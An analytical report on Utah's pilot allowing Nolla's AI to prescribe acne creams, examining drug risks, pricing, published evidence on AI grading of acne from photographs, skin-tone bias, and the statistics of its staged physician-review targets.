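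The required agreement rates also fit this logic. Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement at first, while Nolla's needs 95%. The state hasn't said it based these figures on risk, but it makes sense to tolerate more disagreement about an acne cream than about an antidepressant.

### How much does a prescriber add?

Adults in Utah can already treat their own acne with two of the standard drugs. Benzoyl peroxide has been available without a prescription for decades, and the FDA approved adapalene 0.1% gel for over-the-counter sale in 2016. They can buy both at a drugstore without a diagnosis, usually for less than $20 per small tube.

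The FDA concluded that ordinary people could decide from a label whether a retinoid was suitable for them, which is good evidence for Nolla's claim that acne treatment is low risk. So it would be odd to consider an AI especially dangerous if it asks about allergies and pregnancy before recommending a similar drug.

The availability of effective drugstore treatments also weakens the case that patients need the AI's prescription. Adapalene and benzoyl peroxide together are a first-choice treatment for much mild-to-moderate acne, and adapalene 0.1% works about as well as low-strength tretinoin, often with less irritation. A prescription adds stronger retinoids, clindamycin, higher-strength azelaic acid and products that combine two drugs, which are useful for people who have tried the drugstore products without success. For people who haven't tried them, the most valuable part of the service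 may be the advice and weekly check-ins, neither of which requires prescribing authority.

A wrong prescription can still do more harm than a wrong purchase of the same drug. A woman who buys adapalene without a prescription knows that she is guessing, and may see a doctor if it doesn't work. If an app has examined her face and told her she has acne, she has a reason to trust the diagnosis and keep using the cream.

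### Risks that a cream doesn't remove

Studies of topical tretinoin and adapalene in pregnancy haven't shown a clear increase in birth defects, but the evidence is limited, so physicians usually advise against using them. Tazarotene's label rules out its use in pregnancy. The Office's exclusion covers women who know they are pregnant when they apply. A woman who conceives during treatment is protected only if a check-in includes a question about pregnancy or she remembers the warning. The exclusion is also broader than medically necessary, since physicians often use azelaic acid to treat acne in pregnancy. But a blanket rule is easier to enforce, and it sends these patients to a clinician who can consider azelaic acid.

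Bacteria on the skin can become resistant to clindamycin, especially if the patient uses it alone. Adding benzoyl peroxide reduces the problem. Resistance may not bother the patient, so it wouldn't appear among reported side effects. An app that makes prescriptions quick and cheap could also increase antibiotic use across the state. Fixed pathways could be an advantage over human prescribers here, because the designers could prevent the AI from choosing clindamycin without benzoyl peroxide. The Office names clindamycin as an example but doesn't mention such a rule.

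Irritation from topical treatment passes for most patients, but on darker skin, inflammation can leave brown marks that last for months, and some patients find them more upsetting than the pimples. Calling a strong retinoid "low risk" is a little too generous if nobody tells patients to start slowly.

Restricting the AI to creams limits the harm from the drug, but not the harm from a disease that is mistaken for acne and left untreated. Missing rosacea or an inflamed hair follicle usually means some weeks of discomfort. But a basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, can also look like a pimple that won't heal. It is rare in young adults, but the Office's list of exclusions sets a minimum age and mentions no maximum. A 60-year-old with a single pimple that won't heal should see a clinician, even if the cream is harmless.

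### Does the access argument hold up?

Nolla says it wants to close "the access gap" by sparing people the wait and cost of seeing a dermatologist. Its chief executive, Luis Wenus, spoke of "long waits or going without care altogether" in a statement that Sunil quoted. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, told KSL that Utah has a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices.

In a 2022 survey of 15 large US cities, the staffing company AMN Healthcare found that new patients waited an average of 34.5 days to see a dermatologist, whereas Nolla takes 10–15 minutes. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that about one in three Americans live in a "health-care desert".

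But most people with mild acne don't need a dermatologist. A family physician or nurse practitioner can treat them, often online. In HealthPartners' *Convenient acne treatment starts online*, the Midwestern health company promises a treatment plan from a nurse practitioner in about 24 hours. Amazon One Medical's *Acne treatment* describes a service in which an AI takes the patient's history and a human provider decides on treatment. These services are a fairer comparison for Nolla than a month's wait and a $150 visit:

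| Option | Who decides on treatment | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla Derm | The AI, with staged physician review | $4.99 a month; unclear whether this includes the drug |
| Nolla's Acne Care app, 2025 | The company's service combining AI and clinicians | $59 a month |
| Nurx, December 2024 | A healthcare provider | $40 for the consultation; clindamycin solution from $20 a month |
| HealthPartners, not available in Utah | A nurse practitioner | At most $89 without insurance |
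| Amazon One Medical | A provider, after an AI check-in | Included with membership |
| Drugstore adapalene or benzoyl peroxide | The patient | Usually under $20 for a small tube |

Nolla Derm, at about $60 a year, is the cheapest of the services with a separate price. A Nurx patient on clindamycin solution would pay at least $280 in the first year at the listed prices, including the drug. A single HealthPartners visit costs only about $30 more than a year of Nolla Derm.

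Nolla Health was charging $59 a month for its Acne Care product in September 2025, almost 12 times the price of its Nolla Derm. The AI probably doesn't explain the difference, because for the first 100 patients Nolla is paying for two physicians to check every prescription, which should make Nolla Derm more expensive to run than an ordinary online visit. The price Nolla charges after physicians stop checking most cases will be better evidence of what automation saves.

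Fadul also argued that the AI could free dermatologists to treat melanoma instead of "basic acne cases". It can do so only when patients would otherwise have gone to a dermatologist. If most users would have bought adapalene or used another website, the AI frees very little of a dermatologist's time. If they would have gone without treatment, it improves access to care but doesn't shorten anyone's wait for a skin cancer check. To test either argument, the company would have to ask patients what they would have done without the app.

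### What might come after acne?

Nolla has wider ambitions. In 2025 the company announced that it would develop more apps for specific conditions. Besides younger acne patients and birth control, Fadul told KSL that he sees promise in radiology and in conditions where a test guides treatment, such as urinary tract infections and influenza. The reasons for starting with topical acne treatment apply to these uses very unevenly:

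| Possible expansion | What still applies | What no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| Acne from age 13 | The same low-risk drugs, many of them already in use for teenagers | Simple consent, and no photographs of minors |
| Urinary tract infections | A common condition with clear guidelines | Topical treatment; oral antibiotics affect the whole body, and an infection can spread to the kidneys |
| Influenza | A test can confirm the diagnosis | Time to spare; antiviral drugs work best within two days, and some patients get worse quickly |
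| Birth control | Decades of evidence; one hormonal pill is available without a prescription | Low systemic risk; combined pills can cause clots and require a blood pressure reading |
| Radiology | The AI works from images | A small cost of error; a missed tumor can be fatal |

Treating younger acne patients would be the smallest medical step, and perhaps the most useful one. For urinary infections and influenza, the AI could support its diagnosis with a laboratory result, which it can't do for acne, but there would be less time to correct a mistake. Treating influenza would also conflict with the Office's practice so far of keeping acute care out of its pilots.

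The Office says any later proposal for first prescriptions must have "deterministic, rules-based guardrails" and stick to low-risk care that follows guidelines. A company could write such rules for an uncomplicated urinary infection, because the main questions are whether the patient has a fever, is pregnant or has had several recent infections, and these have fairly definite answers. But good results with acne would be weak evidence that the AI was ready to treat urinary infections, because acne patients could safely wait and could stop their drugs at the first sign of trouble.

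## How well can AI judge acne from photographs and a questionnaire?

In research tests, AI grades ordinary acne from phone photographs about as well as experienced dermatologists do. There is less evidence that it detects when a patient has something other than acne. Nolla has published two figures about its own system, but neither measures this.

### Nolla's two figures

According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations "in real-world cases". Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical advisor, told KSL that it had tested "10,000 plus cases" ahead of time and called the pilot "just a chance to do it live".

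It isn't clear whether the two figures describe the same cases. If they do, clinicians disagreed with the AI in up to 400 of every 10,000 cases, and a description of those cases would be more useful than the percentage. But Fadul may have meant old photographs that staff ran through the software, and the 96% may have come from a smaller group of patients.

The real-world cases may come from Nolla's earlier apps. Athletech News described the US version as offering daily AI skin scans and "clinician-reviewed treatment plans", so its clinicians may have accepted or changed the AI's proposals as part of their normal work. Nolla Health says it cut clinicians' time per patient tenfold in Norway. If the 96% comes from these clinicians, that saving is a reason for caution, because a physician who used to spend ten minutes on a patient would have only one minute to find a reason to disagree. The company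 had a skin cancer screening app in Norway as well as an acne app, so the 50,000 patients it says it treated abroad probably didn't all have acne.

Nolla doesn't seem to have published the details that would let anyone judge the 96%:

- **Sampling:** how many cases there were, and whether Nolla took all of them, a random sample or only those with clear photographs.
- **Severity:** how many patients had mild, moderate or severe acne, and how many didn't have acne.
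- **Skin tone:** how many patients had dark skin, and whether agreement was lower for them.
- **Reviewers:** whether the "licensed clinicians" were dermatologists, and whether they worked for Nolla.
- **Blinding:** whether they chose a treatment before they saw the AI's choice.
- **Follow-up:** whether the patients' skin improved.

Better figures may come, because Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy provides for "statistical validation" by outside auditors.

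### What does agreement measure?

A clinician who agrees with the AI has found its proposal acceptable, but the diagnosis can still be wrong. Suppose a woman has rosacea, the AI misclassifies it as acne and proposes azelaic acid, and a physician looks at the same photographs and approves. Nolla would count this as agreement. Azelaic acid also treats rosacea, so her skin might improve despite the wrong diagnosis. Treatment can also fail when the diagnosis is correct and the physician agrees, for example if a woman with acne is prescribed tretinoin and gives up after a week because her face is peeling.

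Agreement on treatment is also easier to reach than agreement on diagnosis. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports eight approved treatments. Several would probably suit the same patient, and a dermatologist who prefers adapalene may see no reason to reject tretinoin. Doctronic's urgent care study had the same weakness, with 99.2% agreement on treatment but only 81% on diagnosis.

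Automation bias, which the American College of Physicians raised about Doctronic's reviewers, could also affect Nolla's. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) tested this with 302 clinicians from 41 countries who diagnosed skin growths from magnified photographs. Good AI advice made them more accurate, but faulty advice misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. If Nolla's clinicians saw a finished treatment plan with a button to approve it, automation bias may account for some of the 96%. To rule it out, Nolla could have clinicians write down their own diagnosis and treatment before they see the AI's.

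### How a high score can hide the mistakes that matter

Most people who download an acne app have acne, and this alone pushes up the score of almost any system. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 users have ordinary acne and the other 50 have rosacea, folliculitis or something else. One program always answers "acne". A second, more cautious program recognizes 90% of the acne patients and 80% of the others:

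| Per 1,000 users | Always says "acne" | Cautious program |
|---|---|---|
| Acne patients it accepts, out of 950 | 950 | 855 |
| Other patients it catches, out of 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Patients it wrongly treats for acne | 50 | 10 |
| Acne patients it sends to a physician needlessly | 0 | 95 |
| Overall share correct | 95% | 89.5% |

The first program has the better score even though it misses every exception. It would have exactly the 95% agreement that Nolla needs to advance to its next stage if the reviewing physicians noticed all 50 exceptions, and higher agreement if they overlooked some.

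With this mix of patients, a program that was right 96% of the time could be very good or quite poor at spotting patients who don't have acne. One such program might accept every acne patient and catch only 10 of the 50 others, while another might catch all 50 and wrongly refer 40 people with acne. A patient with rosacea would be much safer with the second program.

So Nolla would need to publish how often the AI catches patients who don't have acne and how often it turns away patients who do. It may already have the data. If its 10,000 cases had the mix in this example, about 500 of those patients would not have acne, which is plenty for a good estimate, as long as someone has established what they did have.

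### Grading acne from phone photographs

Researchers have studied acne severity more than any other part of the task. For *Development and accuracy of an artificial intelligence algorithm for acne grading from smartphone photographs*, Seité and colleagues (2019) collected 5,972 phone pictures of 1,072 patients, which three dermatologists graded. The software, which the cosmetics company L'Oréal helped develop, gave the same grade as the dermatologists in 68% of cases.

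Later systems did better. *Automatic Acne Object Detection and Acne Severity Grading Using Smartphone Images and Artificial Intelligence* (Huynh and colleagues, 2022) describes a system trained on 1,572 phone photographs. It matched the experts' grade in 85% of cases on the Investigator Global Assessment, the scale Utah uses for Nolla's cutoff. It was much weaker at finding individual pimples and identifying their type, so an AI can get the overall grade right even when it miscounts the pimples.

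The study closest to Nolla's situation is *Evaluation of an acne lesion detection and severity grading model for Chinese population in online and offline healthcare scenarios* (Gao et al., 2025), which tested one model on pictures from online consultations and from clinics. The model was almost as accurate on the online cases (89.5% graded correctly) as on the clinic cases (89.8%). It was clearly more accurate than junior dermatologists and about as accurate as senior ones.

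These percentages, which range from 68% to 90%, don't show a clear trend because each team used different photographs and the grading scales differed. Choosing the right grade is also easier when a scale has fewer grades. Still, the results make it quite plausible that Nolla's AI can tell mild from moderate acne in a decent photograph.

The studies are less informative about the boundary between moderate and severe acne, which determines whether Nolla's AI may treat a patient. A model with an overall accuracy of 90% could still often classify severe acne as moderate, because severe acne is uncommon and errors on it lower the overall figure only slightly.

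### How often do dermatologists agree with each other?

No laboratory test measures acne severity, so these studies judge AI against the opinion of one or more dermatologists, and dermatologists differ. The Investigator Global Assessment defines its grades with words such as "some", "many" and "a few", and two careful people can choose different words for the same 15 pimples. In clinical trials, the same investigator usually rates a patient at every visit, because a new investigator could give a different grade even if the patient's skin hadn't changed.

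How often raters agree depends on the scale, how much they practiced together, and whether researchers count a difference of one grade as a disagreement. The gap between junior and senior dermatologists in Gao's study suggests that experience matters too.

This disagreement limits what any accuracy figure can show. If two dermatologists gave the same grade to 75 of 100 patients, and an AI matched the first dermatologist on 90, the AI would have learned to grade like the first dermatologist, but its grades wouldn't necessarily be closer to the truth than the second's. The disagreement matters most at Nolla's cutoff between moderate and severe acne.

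### Does a photograph lose much compared with an examination?

Dermatologists can apparently grade acne about as well from photographs as in person. Dermatology Times' *Technology proves better than human eye in acne assessment* covered a JAMA Dermatology study of 60 patients, which compared dermatologists' ratings of patients' own phone pictures with ratings made in person. The study found "strong or excellent agreement across the board". The headline is misleading, because dermatologists made both sets of ratings, and the photographs matched the examination but did not beat it. The study supports photographs as a source of information about acne, but it didn't test an AI.

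In *A Randomized Trial to Evaluate the Efficacy of Online Follow-up Visits in the Management of Acne* (2010), Watson and colleagues assigned 151 patients with mild-to-moderate facial acne to follow-up visits either online or in the office. The online group sent photographs and answered questions, much the same information that Nolla collects. The number of inflamed pimples fell by a similar amount in both groups.

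That is reassuring about Nolla's weekly check-ins. It is less relevant to the first prescription, because dermatologists treated both groups and already knew the patients had acne.

### Telling acne from its look-alikes

In *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network for the Diagnosis and Classification of Rosacea* (2021), Zhao and colleagues tested an AI on rosacea and acne, the two diseases an adult acne service is most likely to confuse. They used 24,736 photographs from a Chinese hospital, of which 18,647 showed rosacea and the rest showed acne, eczema and other conditions. The model distinguished rosacea from acne with 93.1% accuracy.

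That is a good result, but three-quarters of those photographs showed rosacea, while perhaps a few percent of an acne app's users have it. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 users have rosacea, the other 970 have acne, and the model classifies 93% of each group correctly. It would flag about 28 of the 30 people with rosacea, but also about 68 people with acne, so most of its warnings would be false. This would be tolerable for Nolla because a false warning only sends the patient to a physician, although the cost of those referrals might tempt the company to make the AI less cautious.

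Some patients who use an acne app will have skin diseases it wasn't designed to handle. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu et al., 2020) describes a Google system for diagnosing a broader range of conditions. Like Nolla's system, it used photographs and the patient's medical history. On 963 cases from online dermatology services, its diagnosis matched that of a panel of three dermatologists 66% of the time. The rate was 63% for six other dermatologists, 44% for six primary care physicians and 40% for six nurse practitioners.

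The comparison with primary care physicians matters more for Nolla, because they would otherwise treat many of its patients. The AI was clearly better than they were, but its 66% and the dermatologists' 63% are both far below Nolla's 96%. Identifying one skin condition among many is hard, even for specialists who have a history as well as a picture. Nolla's figure is higher mainly because its clinicians were answering an easier question about patients who mostly had the same disease.

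Newer models have been trained on far more pictures. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes PanDerm, which was trained on more than two million skin images. With its help, healthcare workers who weren't dermatologists improved their diagnoses by 16.5% across 128 skin conditions. The study tested AI as an assistant, so the clinician could still reject a bad suggestion. After Nolla's first stage, nobody would be able to do that before the prescription goes out.

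### What about general-purpose models?

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab et al., 2025), also from Google, reports the most relevant test of a general-purpose model. Actors played patients in 105 scenarios and sent skin photographs, heart tracings or medical documents during a text chat with either a primary care physician or AMIE, a medical system built on Google's Gemini. Specialists then rated the consultations without knowing whether a physician or AMIE had conducted them. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians', and the specialists rated it higher on most other measures.

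This result suggests that an AI can ask a useful follow-up question about a rash. Nolla's patients fill out a questionnaire instead, and it isn't clear whether the app adapts its questions to what the photographs show. A fixed form can ask patients with a rash around the mouth about steroid creams only if it asks everyone. The actors also knew their parts, while real patients may leave things out.

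Special training on skin images makes a large difference, at least for small models. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren et al., 2025) reports that Google's small open model Gemma 3 correctly answered 52.5% of multiple-choice questions about skin photographs, while a version with extra medical training got 71.8%. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, so a company today could most likely use a model that scores higher than both. But a strong result for one system doesn't show how well Nolla's undisclosed model performs.

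### Darker skin

Inflamed acne looks red on light skin but can look brown or purple on dark skin. On dark skin, software would underestimate how severe the acne is if it relied on redness, and overestimate it if it counted the brown marks left by healed pimples as active acne.

Physicians have trouble with this as well. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh et al., 2024) tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians on photographs of 46 skin diseases. The dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary care physicians 19%, and both groups did 4 percentage points worse on dark skin. AI suggestions made both groups more accurate, but they widened the primary care physicians' accuracy gap between light and dark skin. Nolla therefore can't assume that its reviewing physicians will correct a bias in the AI, particularly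 if they aren't dermatologists.

In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou and colleagues tested three AI models on 656 pictures of skin growths with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The models did substantially worse than their developers had reported, and worse on dark skin than on light skin. They were built to detect cancer, not acne, and are several years old. The likely cause still applies, because a model learns less about skin that is rare in its training images.

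This is a concern for Nolla because, if many of its test cases came from Norway, most of those patients probably had light skin. Its US app should have added more variety in skin tone since September 2025, but Utah will add little, because fewer than 2% of its residents are Black. If Nolla's patients resemble the state's population, the first 100 will include one or two Black patients, and an AI that failed with both could still have 98% agreement overall. Nolla could also test its AI on existing photographs from elsewhere, chosen to include enough cases of each skin tone to report a separate figure for each.

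### Bad photographs

Patients take pictures in dim bathrooms, with makeup on or with the camera too close to focus. Some phones smooth the skin automatically, which could erase the small whiteheads that distinguish acne from rosacea.

Software can catch some poor photos. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Support Tool for Improving Telemedicine Photo Quality* (Vodrahalli et al., 2023) describes a program that checks a picture and tells the patient what is wrong with it, such as poor lighting or blur. In a test with 98 patients, it reduced the number who sent in a poor picture by 68%. Nolla's guided scan may do something similar, but some poor pictures would still get through, and the AI would have to recognize them and refuse to answer.

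AI can also misjudge a picture that looks fine. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence models*, Young and colleagues (2021) tested AI models that detected melanoma about as well as dermatologists did. Slight changes to the pictures, such as rotating them, led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of the skin growths, depending on the set of pictures. Nolla's five angles offer a way to check for this problem. If the AI reaches different conclusions from the left and right sides of a face, the acne may be uneven, or the AI's judgment may be unreliable. Nolla could also have some patients scan twice and see whether the score changes.

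### Is that good enough for eight creams?

The short list of treatments makes some of these errors less important. If the AI grades mild acne as moderate, the patient gets a slightly stronger cream than she needed. A misdiagnosis can cost her more, so the evidence is strongest where mistakes cost the least:

| What the AI must decide | Best evidence | How much it supports Nolla's use |
|---|---|---|
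| Is the acne mild or moderate? | Gao's test on online and clinic photographs | Fairly well, though not for Nolla's own model |
| Is it severe? | The same studies, with few severe cases | Weakly |
| Is it acne at all? | Zhao on rosacea, Liu on skin conditions in general | Partly; nobody has published a test on people who signed up for an acne app |
| Which of the eight treatments fits? | Nolla's 96% | Weakly, without details of the cases or reviewers |
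| Can she use it safely? | None of these studies | Not at all; it depends on the questionnaire |

The last row is easy to overlook because the photographs get most of the attention. Nolla could only find out how often patients misread a safety question by comparing their answers on the form with what they tell a clinician afterwards.

In *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, sees the lack of proof that such tools work as the industry's biggest obstacle. For acne, such proof wouldn't be especially hard to get. In *Effectiveness of a Machine Learning-Enabled Skincare Recommendation for Mild-to-Moderate Acne Vulgaris*, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-week randomized trial in which the people evaluating patients' skin didn't know which group each patient was in. The trial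 tested skincare advice rather than prescriptions, and one of the listed affiliations is NØIE, a Copenhagen skincare company, so it isn't evidence for Nolla. But Nolla could use the same design by randomly assigning new patients to the AI or to an ordinary online clinician. After 12 weeks, dermatologists who don't know the assignments could judge whose skin is clearer and who never had acne in the first place.

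## What can Nolla's three stages of physician review show?

The three stages can show whether physicians usually accept the AI's prescriptions and whether serious harm is common. The stages include too few patients to reveal rare harms, and in the last stage physicians will look at only about one prescription in ten.

### The stages, as Nolla describes them

Nolla set out the stages in its launch post, which ABC News quoted. In stage one, two licensed physicians "independently review and approve" every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In stage two, the AI issues prescriptions directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. In stage three, a physician reviews 10% of each month's prescriptions, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

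Stage one lasts at least four weeks and stage two at least eight. To move from one stage to the next, Nolla must meet safety targets and get the state's written approval. The targets include 95% agreement with physicians and zero serious adverse events.

Press accounts that seem to contradict each other often describe different stages. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) says that doctors must still review every case, which is true until stage three. Vaidya wrote that the new pilots could eventually provide medications without human review, which is true of most prescriptions in stage three.

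Other differences are real:

| Detail | Nolla's post | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in stage one | Two physicians | "A licensed physician" (ASCO AI in Oncology) |
| Reviews in stage two | At least weekly | Daily (ASCO AI in Oncology) |
| Reviews in stage three | A 10% sample each month | A sample each week (ASCO AI in Oncology) |
| Size of stage two | Up to 500 patients | About the next 500 patients (KSL); the first 500 prescriptions (Sunil) |

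The binding version of the review rules is in the proposal attached to Nolla's contract. Among the public accounts, the company's wording is probably the best guide. Some of the differences between accounts may not be contradictions, since daily reviews would satisfy a rule of "at least weekly" and a physician could read part of the 10% sample every week. But ASCO AI in Oncology and the company contradict each other on the number of reviewers in stage one.

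It also matters whether the limits count patients or, as Sunil says, prescriptions. One patient could get two or three prescriptions, and a physician can more easily agree with renewing a cream that is working than with a first choice of treatment.

Stage two covers "up to" 500 patients. If that is a maximum with no minimum, Nolla could ask to leave the stage after eight weeks with only 150.

### Why is Nolla's target lower than Legion's?

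Utah negotiates each pilot's terms separately, an approach that Banta (2026), in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, describes as customized oversight. The results are quite uneven:

| Pilot | Prior review | Retrospective review of every case | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 filled prescriptions in each group of drugs; no numerical target in the contract | 1,000 patients; no numerical target in the contract | 5–10% a month |
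| Legion Health | 250 requests; above 98% agreement | 1,000 requests; above 99% agreement | Random monthly samples |
| Nolla | 100 patients; 95% agreement | Up to 500 patients; 95% agreement | 10% a month, plus escalations and side effects |

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's target allows at most 4 disagreements between physicians and the AI in the first 250 cases and 9 in the next 1,000. Nolla's target allows 5 in 100 cases and 25 in 500. Legion's target also becomes stricter once the AI's mistakes can reach patients, while Nolla's stays at 5%.

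Milder drugs are a reasonable justification for giving Nolla's AI a lower target than Legion's, even though its task is harder. The type of decision also matters. Legion's physicians answer something close to a yes-or-no question, and for a stable patient the answer is usually yes. With acne, two good dermatologists might not choose the same cream 99% of the time, so a 99% target would partly test whether the AI shared its reviewers' preferences.

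Neither argument applies to the diagnosis. Utah could have set a 95% target for the choice of cream and a much higher one for deciding whether the patient has acne that the AI may treat, but the public accounts mention only one target.

The small number of patients is harder to defend than the 95%. Nolla must complete only 100 cases before prior review ends, compared with 250 for Legion. A first prescription can go wrong in more ways than a renewal, which is a reason to check more cases first.

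### What counts as agreement?

With two physicians in stage one, the agreement rate depends on how Nolla defines agreement. Suppose each physician accepts 95 of 100 prescriptions and their objections are unrelated. Nolla could report about 90% if both must accept, 95% if it counts each physician's reviews separately, or almost 100% if one acceptance is enough. Only the 90% rate would miss the target. Doctronic's trial had the same ambiguity, since its agreement rate rose from 91% to 97% when a second physician's opinion also counted.

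Nolla's description doesn't specify which definition applies. It covers reviews of AI-generated prescriptions, so the agreement rate may leave out patients whom the AI refused to treat. If so, an AI that escalated every doubtful case would have a higher rate. Escalating those cases would be safe for patients, but readers would need to know the share of patients escalated to interpret the rate.

Two independent reviews let Nolla measure how often its physicians disagree with each other, which a single review can't do. An AI that differs from each physician on 5% of patients is doing well if the physicians differ from each other on 8%, but poorly if they differ on only 1%.

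### What would 95 agreements in 100 cases show?

Suppose the physicians agree with the AI in exactly 95 of the first 100 cases. The AI's long-run agreement rate could be higher or lower, because another 100 patients would include more or fewer difficult ones. A confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well. One common version, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

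Here p is the observed rate (0.95), n is the number of cases (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives 93.3% plus or minus 4.5 percentage points, or about 89% to 98%. It is called a 95% interval because, if many groups of 100 patients were reviewed the same way, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. That 95% is unrelated to Nolla's target.

So a result that just meets the target could come from an AI whose prescriptions physicians would reject anywhere from 2% to 11% of the time. With 475 agreements in 500 cases, the interval for the agreement rate narrows to about 93% to 97%.

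The same uncertainty means that a poor system can pass by luck and a good one can fail:

| True agreement rate | Chance of at least 95% in 100 cases | Chance of at least 95% in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 93% | 29% | About 4% |
| 95% | 62% | About 55% |
| 97% | 92% | Over 99% |

Stage two is a decent test if it really includes 500 patients, because an AI at 93% would rarely pass. The same AI would pass stage one more than a quarter of the time, so that stage is a weak test.

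A second attempt would make passing easier. Nolla hasn't explained what happens if it misses the target after 100 patients. If it could continue until a later group of 100 reached 95%, an AI with a true rate of 93% would have a 64% chance of passing within three groups. The state could avoid this by counting every case since the launch.

These calculations assume that each case is independent and that later patients resemble the early ones, and neither assumption is quite true. The first 100 patients downloaded a new app within weeks of news reports about it, and they may be younger or more comfortable with technology than later users. One flaw can also affect many patients, for example if the software misreads pictures from a popular phone. And if Nolla changes the model after stage one, the earlier results come from a system that patients no longer use.

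### What do zero serious harms show?

Seeing no serious harm in 100 patients doesn't mean the risk is zero. If each patient has a risk p of serious harm, the chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that still fits the result, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 100 patients, p is just under 3%, and for 500 it is about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of patients gives an approximate value for p, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

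These figures are upper limits, not estimates. Nobody expects an acne cream to seriously harm 3 patients in 100, but that confidence comes from decades of experience with the drugs, and 100 uneventful cases add very little to it.

The zero-harm target is therefore a poor test of the AI. Suppose the risk of serious harm is 1 in 10,000 with careful prescribing, and a careless AI raises it to 1 in 1,000. In 500 patients, the careful prescriber would have a 95% chance of causing no serious harm, and the careless AI would still have a 61% chance. Lesser harms, such as painful irritation or a retinoid prescribed to someone who turned out to be pregnant, are common enough to compare, so counting them would give the state much more evidence.

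The formula also assumes that Nolla learns of every serious harm and follows patients long enough to see it. A severe allergic reaction usually appears quickly, but a missed disease may take months to become apparent. A patient who joins in the last week of stage one could have used her cream for only a few days when Nolla asks to advance. Even stage two's minimum of eight weeks is shorter than the 12 weeks that some acne treatments need.

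The two stages don't form a single sample of 600 patients either, because two physicians can stop a dangerous prescription during stage one. A clean record in that stage would reflect the work of both the AI and the physicians. Only stage two tests what happens when the AI's decisions reach patients unchecked.

Somebody must also decide what counts as a serious adverse event. In drug trials, the term usually means death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, whatever the cause. Under that definition, one patient hospitalized with appendicitis could stop Nolla from advancing. The company more likely means harms connected to the treatment, in which case a physician, preferably one who doesn't work for Nolla, has to judge whether each harm is connected to it.

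### Checking before and checking after

Physician review before a prescription is sent can prevent harm. If the physician notices that a patient's "acne" is rosacea, the prescription is not sent. The physician can ask for another photograph, choose a different drug or arrange a consultation.

In retrospective review, a physician finds the same mistake after the patient has the prescription. The physician can message her to stop using the cream and offer a replacement, but this works only if she reads the message. By then she may already have used the cream, paid for it and lost some trust in the service.

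The difference between daily and weekly review therefore matters. A patient who gets a prescription in the evening may not pick up the cream until the next day or later, so a physician reviewing cases daily could often check hers before she uses it. With weekly review, she could apply it for several days first. In stage three, the physician may not read her case for weeks, and probably never will.

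A week on the wrong cream does little damage to most acne patients, so retrospective review is easier to accept here than for Doctronic's blood thinners. This reasoning is weaker for a woman who didn't realize that the pregnancy questions applied to her.

Retrospective review lets the state observe what patients do with the AI's prescriptions, including how many have side effects or stop treatment, before physicians reduce their oversight further. A pilot that kept prior review permanently would not provide that information.

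### How approval becomes a habit

If the AI is right 96% of the time, about one case in 25 contains a mistake. After approving 60 sensible prescriptions in a row, a physician expects the next one to be sensible too, and may look less closely at the photographs. Staying alert gets harder as the AI improves. This adds to automation bias, because the reviewer learns from experience to trust the system.

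Nolla's second reviewer reduces the danger further only by catching mistakes the first one misses. If each catches 80% of the AI's mistakes and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. But if they miss the same mistakes, because the same clue isn't visible in the photographs, both will still miss 20%. Each may also check less carefully knowing that a colleague is checking too.

The 95% agreement target adds pressure to agree with the AI, because a sixth objection among 100 patients could keep Nolla in stage one, where it pays two physicians for every prescription. Fadul, who is on the physician team overseeing the pilot, is also Nolla's chief medical advisor. In a borderline case, such as a choice between two reasonable creams, a reviewer connected to the company has a reason to accept the AI's choice. That doesn't mean he or anyone else would approve a bad prescription.

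Nolla or the state could check whether reviewers are paying attention by adding test cases with known mistakes, much as airport security inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. They could also record how long each review takes. A drop from, say, four minutes to 20 seconds would be worrying. Nolla hasn't said whether it does either.

### What does a 10% sample miss?

In stage three, 90% of prescriptions will get no physician review unless the patient has a side effect or the case goes to a clinician. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous mistake in two of them. If physicians read 20 of the 200, there is an 81% chance that they see neither mistake. After nine months, the AI would have made 18 such mistakes, and there would still be a 15% chance that physicians had seen none of them.

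A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any one mistake. If the AI makes the same mistake k times, the chance that the sample misses every instance is 0.9^k, which is 59% for five instances. The AI would have to make the mistake 29 times before physicians had a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Sampling is better at measuring common problems, but it takes time. With 20 reviews a month, one disagreement moves the agreement rate by 5 percentage points, so a fall from 96% to 90% could look like ordinary variation for several months. If Nolla writes 5,000 prescriptions a month, the sample would grow to 500 and measure the rate much more precisely, but more patients would also go unreviewed.

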